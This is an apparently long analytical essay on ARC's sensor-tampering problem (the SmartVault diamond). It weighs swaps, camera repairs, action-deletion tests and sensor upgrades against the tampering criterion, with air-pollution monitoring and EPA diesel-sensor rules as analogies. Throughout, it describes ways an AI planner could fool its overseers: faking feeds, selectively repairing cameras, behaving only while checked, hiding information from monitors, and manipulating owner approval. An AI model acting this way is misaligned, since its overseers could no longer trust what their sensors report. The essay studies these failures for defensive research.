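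If the normal reason requires that every atom stayed in place, the thief stole the diamond when he replaced its first atom. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm similarly held that an object that loses any part is no longer the same object in what he called the strict and philosophical sense, although it may still be the same in a "loose and popular" sense. Requiring every atom to stay in place would be useless as a criterion for tampering, because wiping a diamond probably takes a few atoms off its surface and would therefore count as tampering.

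Christiano's wording avoids this by requiring only an *approximately* stable arrangement. But then the criterion has to specify how many atoms may change, and nothing in physics determines that number. A stone with a tenth of its atoms replaced is not different in kind from one with a ninth replaced. If the rule measures how much of the picture the normal reason accounts for, that share could fall gradually from all to none, and someone would have to choose a cut-off.

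The interval between the two readings matters too. If the thief replaces a few million atoms a minute, then between 7:05 and 7:06 practically the whole stone stays put for the usual reason, its atoms resting undisturbed in their potential wells. A criterion that compares each minute with the one before it passes every minute of the theft. A criterion that compares the last day with the first flags the result. (At that speed the job would take billions of years, so a practical thief would have to work in larger pieces.)

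He could also keep the old atoms and put them back together at home in their original arrangement. This is like the ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, in which people replace every plank of a ship over many years and somebody builds a second ship from the discarded planks. Each ship has a claim to be the original, but they can't both be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several competing answers, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

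One answer to puzzles of this type is that there may be no fact about whether one object is the same as another. Gareth Evans and Nathan Salmon gave a short argument that identity itself cannot be indeterminate. Suppose it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*. It is determinate that *a* is *a*, so *a* has a property that *b* lacks, that of being determinately identical with *a*. Things with different properties are different things, so *a* is not *b*, and Evans and Salmon conclude that the matter was not indeterminate after all. Defenders of indeterminate identity accept that *a* is not determinately *b* but deny that this makes the two determinately distinct.

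One can also say that the vagueness is in the words, because "the diamond" has never had a meaning precise enough to cover piecemeal replacement. Either way, a planner still needs a verdict on each plan, and describing the diamond atom by atom has not revealed a boundary between the original diamond and a new one.

### Is a swap sensor tampering at all?

Nobody touches a sensor in either swap, so a test that asks which component somebody changed would find nothing wrong with the camera.

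Swapping the diamond counts as sensor tampering under some uses of the term but not others, and the Alignment Research Center's post contains both. In discussing the heist, Christiano contrasts a robber who tampers with the sensors with one who replaces the diamond with a fake, and he later lists the two as separate bad explanations for a good picture. But the post also proposes a practice problem in which a robot moves around a grid of walls, rocks and a diamond. Two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them, and a pressure plate reports the weight of whatever is on it. The robot can push diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and later a diamond-weight object onto the plate. Christiano describes such plans as tampering with sensors, although the robot only moves rocks and leaves the sensors alone.

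The wider usage fits the fake well, because a fake on the pedestal makes the camera show success when there is none, which is what matters about tampering. The wider usage doesn't clearly fit the replica, because whether the camera's report is false depends on what it was supposed to mean. The report is correct if the owner uses it to check that a diamond of this grade is in the vault, but wrong if the heir uses it to check that her grandmother's stone is there.

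Christiano doesn't think much depends on this. After suggesting his definition of "not stealing", he adds that "we ultimately don't care about the semantics" and that what matters is realistic situations where people appear to be safe. This is reasonable as far as the word "tampering" goes, since an owner whose heirloom is swapped for a copy has lost it whether or not we call the swap tampering.

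The definition of "not stealing" also has a gap. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, Charlie Steiner imagines copying somebody's diamond, then forging evidence that he had swapped the two and that the owner had covered it up. He would use publicity to ruin the owner's reputation, convince the world that he held the original and sell his copy for a fortune. The real diamond never moves and appears on camera for the normal reason at every level of detail, yet much of its value has gone to somebody else. This could be classed as fraud rather than theft, but then the definition covers only the stone and not what the owner wanted from it.

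Replicas are harder to dismiss when they replace people instead of diamonds. Suppose the cameras show a family safely at home, but somebody has taken the real family away and left exact copies in their place. Most people would want an alarm, including many who think the investor has no complaint about his diamond. *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* recalls that members of the Extropians mailing list, an early online forum for people interested in transforming humanity through technology, argued for years without progress over whether an exact physical replica of a person, built from different atoms of the same kind, would be the same person. If the system flags the replacement, people can at least debate that question before the AI acts.

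Imperfect copies of people are also more dangerous than imperfect copies of diamonds. A replacement person might look and talk like the original but make slightly different moral judgments, for reasons nobody understands well enough to test. An investor who accepts any diamond of the right grade can list the properties that determine the grade, but nobody has such a list for people. A strict criterion may therefore be appropriate for people, even if it seems fussy for the investor's diamond.

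### Does the predictor keep track of the same objects as people do?

The verdicts so far assume that the predictor's notion of "the same diamond" roughly matches the owner's. Ramana Kumar objects that the predictor's apparent notion of a lasting object might work only in situations like the training cases. This objection is directly relevant to swaps.

In his comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Kumar points out that the owner cares about an explanation in terms of the world (there was a diamond in the vault and the cameras worked), while the criterion uses one in terms of the predictor's circuits. Both explanations are true on the clean training set, but on a new plan one may be true when the other is not.

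In Vikrant Varma's version, the predictor might rely on an alien philosophy that explains its forecasts very well but includes a notion of object permanence that people would reject. A robber with the abilities of an advanced AI could then arrange a theft that, by the predictor's standards, leaves the diamond where it was.

Christiano was willing to assume that the predictor's model of the world is arbitrarily strange, so long as it produces the appearance of stable diamonds. He set aside cases where the predictor is mistaken and the picture does change, since people can then train it on the new footage. He wanted Varma to describe the alien notion itself and how a model would implement it, and he was happy for the example to use invented physics. He doubted that such an example exists, as he had with Kumar's objection.

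Swapping the diamond for an identical one comes fairly close to being a borderline case. Suppose the predictor represents the vault as a list of what kind of object is in each place, with an entry such as "round two-carat diamond, on the pedestal". Training adjusts the predictor only to predict the footage correctly. The footage is the same whichever of two identical stones is on the pedestal, so training gives the predictor little reason to distinguish them.

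Now the predictor has to forecast a plan in which a thief exchanges the stones. If it works through the exchange step by step, it will compute an empty pedestal and then a refilled one. The entry for 7:06 then comes from what the thief did, not from the entry for 7:05. A sub-explanation that leaves out the refilling accounts for the ordinary days but not for this one, so the rule flags the plan, as Christiano would expect. But the predictor might skip the exchange because it makes no difference to the list. Its calculation would then be the same as on a day when nobody came, so the normal reason would cover it completely and the plan would pass, even though the heir's diamond was gone.

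Christiano could fairly answer that a predictor like this doesn't represent the theft, so it has no hidden knowledge to extract. His proposal is meant to detect tampering that the model can distinguish from normal operation, and the model can't distinguish this swap. Even so, the theft from the heir would go undetected. The shortcut is much less likely with a fake. A fake differs from a diamond in ways that will eventually show up in some footage, for instance under another kind of light, so an accurate predictor has to distinguish the two.

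### A tag that proves which stone it is

If footage can't distinguish two identical stones, the heir could mark hers. GIA, which grades diamonds, already inscribes report numbers on stones with a laser so that buyers can match a stone to its record. But anyone who can read an inscription can copy it onto another stone.

GIA (2021) describes a diamond that arrived at its Antwerp laboratory with the report number of a different stone, which GIA had graded in 2010. The original was untreated, but the second stone had undergone high-pressure, high-temperature treatment. It weighed 1.497 carats, one milligram less than the original's 1.502, and was 0.06 millimetres shallower. Small differences like these were enough to show that it was not the same stone.

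The replacement in an earlier fraud was a closer match. GIA (2018) reports that somebody had apparently chosen a treated diamond to resemble a particular untreated one and given it convincing false inscriptions. It had the same colour grade and better clarity, and at more than six carats it was only 0.4 milligrams heavier. Infrared spectroscopy, which measures the light that a material absorbs, easily exposed it. In both frauds the replacement was a real diamond with a false history, but its true history had left traces in the stone. The atom-for-atom replica is a special case because it has no such traces. For swaps that people can actually carry out, better measurements of the stone may give the heir most of what they want.

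A participant in the online discussion of ARC's work proposed a mark that is much harder to copy. The diamond would contain a tiny security tag, powered by incoming light, that stores a cryptographic secret. A laser would continuously send the tag challenges, and a high-speed camera would record its replies. The tag would use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds the secret without revealing anything about it, so even someone who had watched the replies for years couldn't produce the next one.

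This would let a sensor check, in part, whether the diamond is numerically the same one. An ordinary fake would fail because it couldn't answer the challenges. The faked feed would also fail, since an old recording contains answers to old challenges. To succeed, the thief would have to extract the secret or move the tag into a lookalike between two frames, or connect the tag to the equipment that fakes the picture. None of these is physically impossible, but a fast enough camera could make them extremely difficult.

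However, the tag's replies show only that the tag is present. If the thief moves it to another stone, the replies continue. Christiano's perfect replica would also defeat it, because an atom-for-atom copy includes the tag and the memory that stores the secret. And if the owner ordered an exchange, the tag would trigger an alarm unless somebody told the system to expect a new tag.

Another participant agreed that cryptography could help a great deal against someone intercepting signals on their way into a data centre, but considered the tagging step the weak point. Hardware that destroys its secret when it detects a thief still needs sensors to do so, and the thief can attack those sensors first.

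## Is it tampering when the AI repairs a broken camera?

Suppose the vault's camera fails at 7:05 and the screen goes dark. The diamond is still on its pedestal and nobody has come near it. The AI's plan sends a robot arm to reconnect a loose cable, and by 7:10 the screen shows the diamond again.

Repairing a broken camera looks a lot like faking the feed. In both cases the AI changes the equipment between the diamond and the screen, and that change produces a good reading. But the repaired camera shows what is really in the vault, so an owner should want the AI to make the repair.

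Whether the criterion flags the repair depends on how the normal reason is described. "The camera records light from the diamond" is true at 7:10, so the repair passes. "A camera that the AI has not touched records light from the diamond" is false at 7:10, so the criterion flags the repair. If the AI never touched a camera in the clean training set, both descriptions fit every case in it, and the data give no reason to prefer the first.

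Mark Xu, who developed ARC's proposal with Christiano, told Filan (2023) in a podcast interview that he hopes to flag any quantity that stayed constant in training and then takes a new value. This would flag the faked feed. Xu acknowledged that the approach may flag too much, since it would also flag the date 2024 for a model trained only on dates before 2023.

If the predictor computes whether the AI has changed the camera, and the answer was always no in training, the first repair also triggers the alarm.

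For unfamiliar defences, Xu proposes ignoring how the diamond stayed in the vault. He told Filan that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but may be there for any reason, even because the AI beat the devil at chess. The AI may therefore influence anything that happens before light leaves the diamond. Repairing the camera affects a later step, so it needs a further exemption, under which the camera may be in working order for any reason. This exemption seems harmless, because a working camera shows the room's current state no matter who fixed it, while a recorder that receives an old picture doesn't. But the exemption requires a definition of "working order", and a camera can be partly repaired.

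### From a clean lens to an invented picture

The mildest repair is wiping dust off the lens. The light takes the same path as before and nothing inside the camera changes, so only a ban on touching the camera would rule it out. But the ε rule could flag it if technicians did all the wiping in the clean training set, just as it could flag an exchange of the investor's stones by anyone but his dealer. The owner could prevent this by letting the AI do some repairs during data collection that are simple enough for people to follow completely.

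Replacing a part is less clear-cut. If the AI swaps a burnt-out image sensor for another of the same model, few owners will care. But suppose the old sensor also recorded a band of infrared in which glass looks different from diamond, and the new one doesn't. The picture at 7:10 is true, and light from the diamond produced it, so the repair passes, even though the camera can no longer distinguish the diamond from a glass fake.

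The AI can also repair a camera with software. Suppose some pixels have died, and the AI writes a program that fills each gap with the average of the surrounding pixels, a simple form of interpolation. Forbidding this on principle would be odd, because most colour cameras already interpolate. Each pixel measures only red, green or blue light, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. About two-thirds of the numbers in an ordinary colour picture are therefore estimates that were already part of the normal reason.

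Averaging neighbouring pixels no longer works once the dead area covers the whole diamond. If the diamond fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, it takes up 10,000 of the picture's two million. While the dead pixels are scattered, each estimate depends on light that left the diamond and landed a pixel or two away. If the whole square dies, averaging can only spread the surrounding colours inwards, and the screen shows a smear of velvet where the diamond should be. To bring the diamond back, the program needs another source, such as the last good frame or a general model of what diamonds look like. The program has then invented the diamond on the screen, which would stay there even if a thief took the real one.

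The proportion of filled-in pixels is a poor guide to whether a repair is tampering. The square with the diamond makes up only 0.5% of the picture, so a rule that accepts any picture if the normal reason accounts for 99% of it would let the program paint in the entire diamond. It makes more sense to trace where the values came from for the pixels that lead a viewer to conclude there is a diamond.

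Some cases still fall in between. If half the square is dead and the program fills in the rest of the stone by symmetry, a theft would show up in the live half, but a chip in the dead half would not show up at all. The picture is good enough for an owner who only wants to know whether the diamond is there, but not for one who is checking its condition, because part of the picture is invented.

### Cameras the AI broke and cameras it leaves broken

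Suppose the AI itself pulled the cable out at 7:05 and plugged it back in at 7:10. If nothing else happened while the cable was out, the final picture is as good as after any other repair, and it shows the same undisturbed diamond. A criterion based only on this picture can't distinguish an AI that disconnected the camera and then reconnected it from one that repaired a camera it hadn't broken.

ARC's criterion won't catch breaking the camera either, because it applies only to readings that look good, and a blank screen doesn't. But people who watch the forecast footage will give the plan a lower score for the five dark minutes, so the planner has no reason to include an outage unless it hides something worse. For example, raters may well prefer five dark minutes to footage of a thief walking off with the diamond.

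Flagging the repair as tampering would be a mistake, because it would give an AI that had broken a camera by accident a reason to leave it broken. It seems better to penalise the outage, find out what happened during it, and leave the repair unflagged. Rewarding the AI for each repair would also be unwise, since it could then earn rewards by breaking cameras and then fixing them.

An AI can mislead people even when every repair it makes is good. Imagine ten rooms, each with one diamond and one camera. All ten cameras fail, and a thief takes three diamonds. The AI knows which three, and it repairs five cameras, all in rooms that still have their diamonds. Each of the five pictures is true and appears for the normal reason at every level of detail.

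The owner will probably conclude too much from seeing five diamonds. If the AI had picked five cameras at random, the chance of seeing five diamonds would have been 1 in 12, because only 21 of the 252 possible choices avoid all three empty rooms. Five diamonds would then have been fairly good evidence against a theft on that scale. But the AI chose cameras in rooms that still had diamonds, so the owner was certain to see five as long as five were left.

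Local governments in the United States face a similar temptation, because regulators often rely on them to monitor their own air. Turning a monitor off on polluted days makes the air look cleaner than it was, even if every recorded reading is accurate. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for monitors that tend to go offline when local authorities expect worse air, as indicated by the air quality alerts that counties issue from their own forecasts. One monitor in Jersey City, which people suspected officials of deliberately shutting down during a notorious traffic jam in 2013, took 33% fewer samples on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, Mu and colleagues found clusters with similar behavior in 14 metropolitan areas.

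The selection can also come from changes in the thing being measured. Under one federal schedule, monitors sampled the air only once every six days. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the other days. He attributes this to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the standard. Accurate monitors could therefore still give a misleading picture of the air people breathed.

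Applying the criterion to the combined pattern "every working camera shows a diamond" may expose selective repair, which testing each camera separately will not. On the clean training set, this pattern holds because all the diamonds are in place, but after selective repair it holds because the AI left certain cameras off. The test only helps if the explanation covers which cameras are working and why. An easier precaution is for the owner to choose the order of repairs or decide it by drawing lots.

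### Deleting half of a plan

ARC has considered another way to separate honest plans from tampering, which relies on tampering being fragile. The account in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* comes from a former researcher who spent just over a year on ARC's theoretical work and became sceptical of the programme.

The test requires a predictor that can forecast what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of the actions in its plan. The plan counts as tampering if deleting some of its actions leads to a forecast in which the cameras contradict each other, with one showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal.

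An honest plan that includes locking the door shows why this might work. Without that action, the robber takes the diamond and both cameras show an empty pedestal. The outcome is bad, but the cameras agree. If the plan instead fakes the picture on both cameras, removing one fake leaves one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal.

Repairs are a hard case for this test. Suppose both cameras are blank and the AI repairs them one at a time. After the first repair, one camera shows the diamond and the other shows nothing. Whether that is a contradiction depends on how one treats a blank screen. If a blank screen counts as no evidence either way, the repair passes the test.

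Now suppose the cameras are frozen instead. Both recorders froze while the owner had the diamond out for cleaning, so the screens still show an empty pedestal even though he has put the diamond back. The table compares the two repairs with a plan that fakes the feeds of two working cameras after a theft. Each entry gives the picture on the first camera, then the second.

| Actions left in the plan | Repairing two blank cameras | Repairing two frozen cameras | Faking two feeds after a theft |
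|---|---|---|---|
| None | blank, blank | empty, empty | empty, empty |
| First camera only | diamond, blank | diamond, empty | diamond, empty |
| Second camera only | blank, diamond | empty, diamond | empty, diamond |
| Both cameras | diamond, diamond | diamond, diamond | diamond, diamond |

The last two columns are identical. The half-done repair of the frozen cameras produces the same contradiction as half-done tampering, so the test flags the repair. No refinement of the test could distinguish the two plans using only these forecasts.

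The test can also be too lax when cameras are blank. If a thief blinds both cameras before taking the diamond, and the AI then feeds an old picture to each, the forecasts match the first column. A rule that allows honest repairs of blank cameras will also allow this use of old pictures.

A third sensor that still works would help distinguish the repair from tampering. With a pressure plate under the diamond, the frozen cameras conflict with the plate before the AI does anything, and the repair removes the conflict. In the theft, the cameras and the plate all show that the diamond is gone until the AI starts faking their readings. The test could therefore flag a plan only if carrying out part of it creates a conflict that wasn't there at the start. But if a thief has already hacked both cameras to show the diamond still in place, the AI could put a rock of the right weight on the plate. This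 also removes a conflict, so the amended test would not flag it.

The critique gives its own example of a false alarm. A robber tries to steal the diamond and doctor the cameras so that nobody notices. The AI protects the diamond and defends every camera. If we delete the actions that protect the diamond and those that defend half the cameras, the robber takes the diamond, the cameras still defended show an empty pedestal, and the others show his fake picture. The test therefore flags the AI, even though it did only honest work. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no proposed solution.

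This problem can arise whenever an AI keeps sensors accurate, whether by defending or repairing them. Some sensors would be wrong without the AI's actions, so deleting some of those actions can always leave accurate sensors next to inaccurate ones. The test is therefore least reliable for an AI whose job includes looking after the cameras.

Another difficulty is that a plan with 50 actions has 2⁵⁰ possible selections of actions to delete, about a quadrillion. The critique treats this as a minor problem, since an efficient search could probably find the revealing ones. But a plan could make the search much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an AI that begins by installing a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any of those actions prevents the tampering entirely,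 so there is no half-finished fake to notice.

If the AI installs only one device, deleting that installation along with one of the fakes gets around it. If the AI installs a hundred, deleting a random half of the plan has less than one chance in 10³⁰ of removing them all. The Alignment Research Center also mentions a less contrived possibility, in which the surroundings are so chaotic that changing an early action alters what the AI can do much later. In that case, tampering might succeed only if the AI carries out every part of it.

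The AI could also pay somebody else to do the tampering. If the plan contains a single payment to a firm that doctors both cameras, deleting the payment prevents all the tampering, while keeping it makes both cameras show the fake. The Alignment Research Center suggests, as a separate safeguard, that people could closely supervise the AI's actions for signs of this kind of delegation.

### Deleting reasons instead of actions

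The critique expects ARC to answer the case of hired tamperers by deleting parts of the explanation rather than physical actions. The explanation of the faked pictures includes "the firm doctors the first camera" and "the firm doctors the second camera", and deleting one of these makes the pictures contradict each other, even though the plan contained only one payment. The critique does not understand how this would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and the critique cannot tell whether deleting that fact would make the pictures contradict each other too. It acknowledges that it may have misunderstood the proposal.

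Xu's interview gives a more definite version, with a camera and a scale. Suppose a diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the readings were independent, both sensors would report a diamond in only a quarter of cases. They both report one in half, because the diamond causes both readings. Any explanation that accounts for, say, 99.9% of what happened in training must include this common cause.

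Each sensor also has its own faults, and occasionally both give a false positive together. This is so rare in training that an explanation can leave it out and still reach 99.9%. Given a plan, the Alignment Research Center would look for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little as possible of their agreement. Such an explanation exists for a plan that exploits both faults. It includes the camera's fault and the scale's fault but leaves out the link between the two faults and the joint result. No such explanation exists for an honest defence, because the diamond causes both readings and the explanation has to include the diamond's link to them.

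This seems to handle repairs better than deleting actions does, since the repaired sensors agree because of the diamond. But they also agree because the AI mended both of them, a combination that may never have occurred in training. Whether the repair passes again depends on how finely the explanation describes the camera. If the explanation treats "in working order" as one condition, the link from the diamond to both sensors applies as usual and the repair passes. If it treats "in working order because the AI mended it" as a separate condition, it may be able to omit the combination of two mended sensors, just as it omitted the combination of two faults.

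Nobody can yet say which description such a method would produce. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) put the two-sensor idea aside until it had a better account of explanations. The critique also appeared before much of ARC's current programme took shape, according to ARC's more recent overview.

### Checking a repair

To check whether a camera was working again, an engineer would probably point it at something she already knew, without studying the repair plan. Laboratories check their instruments the same way, using reference objects with independently measured properties.

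In the vault, the owner could put a card with a random six-digit number on the pedestal. An old recording can't show the number, and a program that guesses has a one in a million chance of being right. The card has to go exactly where the diamond sits, because otherwise a program that fakes only that part of the picture would pass. The owner should also view the bare pedestal through the camera, to check that it would show the diamond missing.

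A different card, printed with random black and white dots each the size of one pixel in the picture, would measure how much of the picture is interpolated. The software can't work out a missing dot from its neighbours, so it would get about half of the missing dots wrong. If 1% of the 10,000 pixels in the square were dead, roughly 50 dots would come out wrong. This check finds the filled-in pixels without anyone having to read the software.

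But a check covers only the moment it takes place. If the AI can tell when it is being checked, it can transmit the live picture for those few minutes and the old one afterwards, much as cities kept their air cleaner on monitored days. Laboratories therefore like to use some "blind" references, which the operator cannot distinguish from ordinary work. The owner could do the same by occasionally swapping the diamond, without notice, for a similar-looking stone with a known flaw.

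A second instrument that the repairer can't reach provides a continuous check. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) studied a reform in China that transferred pollution monitoring stations from local governments to firms chosen by the central government. Local governments responded by doing more business with the firms assigned to monitor them. According to the paper's slides, a firm's chance of winning such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 12.5%. After these contracts, the stations reported 6% less fine-particle pollution, but satellites showed no change. Like an AI that repairs cameras, the firms were allowed to handle the equipment.

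All these checks assume that somebody can still get a true reading from somewhere. The Alignment Research Center worries about cases where nobody can, because the AI has also corrupted the sensors that would record a check's result and no sequence of actions can restore them. It imagines tiny machines that have taken the room apart and replaced its contents with imitations. If somebody broke an egg there, the machines would make a cracking sound and produce a yolk. They could presumably also show the right six digits. Installing a new camera wouldn't help if the AI searched for new sensors and corrupted each one it found.

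An AI's own need for accurate sensors might not stop it from tampering with them. The Alignment Research Center says the AI could build other sensors for its own use, or hide the real information in a harmless-looking video that only it can decode. It might also tamper even if that made it less capable.

Asking a second AI to design a check is risky because the check could itself tamper with the sensors and produce convincing evidence of a problem that never existed. One possible safeguard is to trust only short checks, on the assumption that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than staging it from scratch. ARC gives an example where this fails, in which tampering that takes 10*N* + 100 steps needs *N* steps to undo. A simple attempt of 200 steps then takes 10 steps to expose. But 2,200 steps of tampering would take 210 to expose, more than the 200 needed to stage the simple attempt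 from scratch, so more extensive tampering would look less suspicious.

The owner can avoid that problem by using only checks he fully understands, such as holding up a card, but these are weak against a very capable opponent. The Alignment Research Center claims only that such failures are possible and has not tried to estimate how likely they are.

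## When does approval make a sensor change legitimate?

Suppose the AI proposes to replace the vault's camera with a sharper one, and the owner agrees. The robot arm takes down the old camera, which still works, and mounts the new one. The diamond is still on its pedestal, and the screen now shows it in more detail.

The criterion may flag every picture the new camera takes. The clean training set contains only footage from the old camera, so the predictor's usual calculation includes steps for that camera's lens, image sensor and recording software. If the explanation describes the camera in that much detail, the different steps needed to forecast the new footage have a share of zero under the ε rule. Unlike a repair, which can return a camera to a familiar state, an upgrade leaves it permanently in an unfamiliar one.

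The owner's permission doesn't make the criterion accept the new camera, because permission plays no part in how light becomes a picture. If the AI had installed the same camera without asking, the footage and its explanation from the diamond to the screen would be the same. An explanation that went back far enough would include the owner's approval, but it could just as well include approval that the AI had tricked him into giving. The owner therefore needs some way to make the criterion accept the new camera, and he needs to know which approvals should count.

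### Three ways to accept a new camera

The most thorough remedy is to collect a new clean training set with the new camera. If ε is 0.0002, as in the earlier example, an owner who relies on spot checks must examine about 15,000 independent cases and find no tampering to be 95% confident that the share of cases with tampering is below ε. At one case a minute, this takes more than ten days, and far longer if neighbouring minutes are too alike to count separately. He can avoid the spot checks by going back to a weak AI for a while, but the diamond is less well protected during that time.

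A new set also has to include the rare harmless events again. Suppose a certain kind of servicing accounts for three in every 10,000 cases that look good, which is enough to pass. If shares are estimated by simple counting, there is about a one-in-three chance that a new set of 15,000 cases will include this servicing three times or fewer, and the rule would then flag it.

Running both cameras side by side makes this easier. Whenever the old camera's picture passes the old criterion, the new camera's picture of the same moment can go into the new set. The vault keeps its old protection during the changeover, but any mistake the old criterion makes carries over into the new set. The method also requires that the old camera still work.

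The owner could instead describe the normal reason in terms that fit both cameras, such as "a working camera films a diamond that is there". The new footage would then pass immediately. But such a description leaves out whatever distinguishes the cameras, including anything that only the old one could detect.

American regulators faced such a choice with diesel engines. Many of these engines spray diesel exhaust fluid, a mix of urea and water, into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Operators can water the fluid down, so most manufacturers fitted a sensor that measures its quality directly. The engine slows down when it detects a fault. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Fact Sheet* (2026) acknowledges that a broken sensor could therefore slow a vehicle that had enough fluid and no emissions problem.

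EPA's *DEF Quality Monitoring Using Alternate Sensor Technologies* (2026), a letter to manufacturers, confirms that they may use nitrogen oxide sensors in the exhaust to infer the quality of diesel exhaust fluid, instead of measuring it directly. They may also make this change to existing engines through a software update, which EPA won't treat as tampering. In EPA's *Trump Administration Announces Latest Action to Address Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) System* (2026), Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins described the new method as monitoring "the pollutants we are targeting" rather than the fluid itself.

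Broadly described, nothing has changed, because both methods detect watered-down fluid, but they differ in the details. The exhaust method works only while the engine is injecting fluid, which typically requires exhaust of at least 190 °C, and in most engines it misses some levels of dilution. The tank sensor also has weaknesses, such as errors when the fluid contains too many bubbles. According to DieselNet's *US EPA issues new guidance on DEF quality sensors* (2026), manufacturers could always use other methods if they showed that they worked, but since 2016 or 2017 only one manufacturer had kept using exhaust sensors to meet the requirement.

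The third remedy is to keep a separate normal reason for each equipment configuration and judge each picture by the one for the configuration in use. This avoids loosening the description, but the number of configurations grows quickly. If the chain from the lens to the screen has ten parts and each comes in three versions, there are 59,049 combinations, and the owner will have data on very few of them. The system must also know which configuration is in use, which gives the AI one more reading to falsify. If it can misreport the camera model, it can pick the configuration with the loosest normal reason.

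Using a separate normal reason for each camera also leaves the changeover unchecked. Suppose the old camera takes its last picture at 7:05 and the new one takes its first at 7:10. If somebody swaps the diamond between those times, each picture can still be normal by the standard for its own camera.

### Replacing a spoiled sensor with an identical one

In an online discussion of ARC's work, John Maxwell proposed a way to train a predictor to treat a sensor as a type of device instead of a particular object on the wall. His example uses a microphone in the corner of the vault.

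A robot arm sabotages a microphone so that it no longer picks up footsteps. People then throw it away and install another with identical factory specifications, and somebody walks beneath the new one in full view of the camera. The trainers splice the sound into a single recording, which contains the first microphone's output until the sabotage begins, a "tampering active" signal while the sabotage lasts, and then the second microphone's recording of the footsteps. They leave the replacement out of both the recording and the camera footage. The predictor has to forecast the spliced recording from the arm's movements and the edited footage.

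A predictor will score badly if it forecasts silence from the sabotaged microphone, and well if it forecasts what an intact microphone of the same type would have picked up. Replacing a microphone with another of the same specification doesn't change that forecast, so such replacements should stop causing false alarms.

However, another participant objected that a predictor trained on sensors that aren't really there could also score well by learning how the trainers make their recordings. It would then be right about every spliced recording, but nobody could tell what it would forecast in a vault where no one splices recordings. Maxwell suggested improving the fakes until a classifier can't easily distinguish them from real recordings. This would help only as long as the predictor is no better than the classifier at telling them apart.

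An upgrade is a harder case than a like-for-like replacement because it also changes the sensor's specification. Maxwell suggested training on modified sensors, such as a camera whose picture is upside down, along with a written description of each modification. If this worked, the owner could take down the old camera and still ask what it would have shown. A plan that looks fine through the new camera but not through the old one would deserve closer inspection.

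ARC's worry about an AI that corrupts every camera it finds also applies here. Such an AI would have corrupted the old camera if it had still been there, so the correct answer to "what would the old camera have shown?" is a faked picture.

### What the owner has to know

In all three remedies, the system comes to trust the new sensors that the owner approves, so careless approval can do as much damage as a loose definition.

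Imagine that the vault's old camera shows the whole room, slightly blurred. In March the AI recommends one that is sharp enough to show scratches on the diamond but covers only the pedestal and a metre around it. Everything the AI tells the owner is true, and he approves the change. A hatch in the side wall is now out of view. In September a thief takes the diamond. In the plan with the best-looking forecast, a robot arm comes out of the hatch and slips a photograph in front of the lens between two frames. The old camera would have shown the arm crossing the room.

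The owner gave his approval before the AI installed the camera, which protects him from a cruder trick in which the AI installs a rigged camera first and asks afterwards. He would then judge the camera by its own pictures, and one rigged to show a perfect diamond would impress him.

He also approved a specific camera in a specific position. If he had told the AI to improve the cameras as it saw fit, he would have accepted the narrow view without knowing about it, along with any recording software the AI added later. But approval can also be too specific, because an owner who has to approve every small part will probably start saying yes without reading the requests.

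It is less clear whether his approval was informed. The new camera's data sheet gave its angle of view, so he could have worked out that the hatch would be out of view, but he was thinking about scratches. It would help to require every proposal to list what the old sensor can detect and the new one can't, since the AI already has reason to mention the advantages. But even with a complete list of losses, he would not have known what mattered most, which was what the AI would do at the hatch in September.

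Proper exhaust fluid is 32.5% urea. In one of the letter's examples, an engine exceeds the pollution limit when the concentration falls below 26%, but its sensors detect the problem only below 21%. An operator who keeps the fluid between 21% and 26% can therefore exceed the limit undetected. EPA can still approve an engine with such a gap if the manufacturer demonstrates that operators are sufficiently unlikely to aim for the undetected range.

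The letter calculates the savings from diluting the fluid in an excavator with a two-gallon tank. At $3 a gallon, diluting it by 15% saves 90 cents a tank. The operator has to refill more often because the engine compensates by injecting more of the weak fluid. He also risks letting the concentration fall below 21% by mistake, which would slow the engine down. EPA concludes that hardly anyone would dilute the fluid.

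This argument seems right for people with excavators, but it is a poor reason to accept a blind spot in a vault run by a planner, because a search can find a narrow target with almost no extra computation, as it can with Carmichael numbers.

The owner's approval should also not be a product of the AI's influence, though the AI can still advise him, since he needs its expertise. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant trained to keep its user satisfied. It might gradually change the user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, for instance by making him more inclined to give high ratings. The ratings would be sincere, but they would no longer be evidence that the assistant was doing what he originally wanted.

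An AI can also obtain approval by changing the owner's circumstances rather than his opinions. If it lets the old camera fail every few days, he will soon agree to almost any replacement. Frequent sensor failures helped persuade EPA to encourage a less direct way of measuring exhaust fluid. Nothing suggests that anyone caused those failures in order to change the rule, but an AI that maintains its own sensors could cause failures to get a replacement approved. One precaution is for the owner to write the requirements himself, such as a view of the whole room and 25 frames a second, and let the AI choose only among cameras that meet them.

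Whether the AI was already planning the photograph in March matters less than one might expect. If a single plan contains both the upgrade and the photograph, the criterion can assess them together. If the system makes a new plan every day, the March plan may have been innocent, and the September plan may only exploit the camera already in place. In that case the approval was valid, but it covered only the camera. With the photograph in place, the camera still doesn't show the diamond for the normal reason, because no light from the diamond reaches the lens. By approving the upgrade in March, the owner gave up the chance to see the arm for himself if the criterion missed it.

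### Asking about one action while the AI takes another

Approval is also a kind of sensor reading, and an AI trained on people's ratings may be able to alter them before they reach the training program. Uesato's team at DeepMind designed a training method called decoupled approval to remove the incentive to do this.

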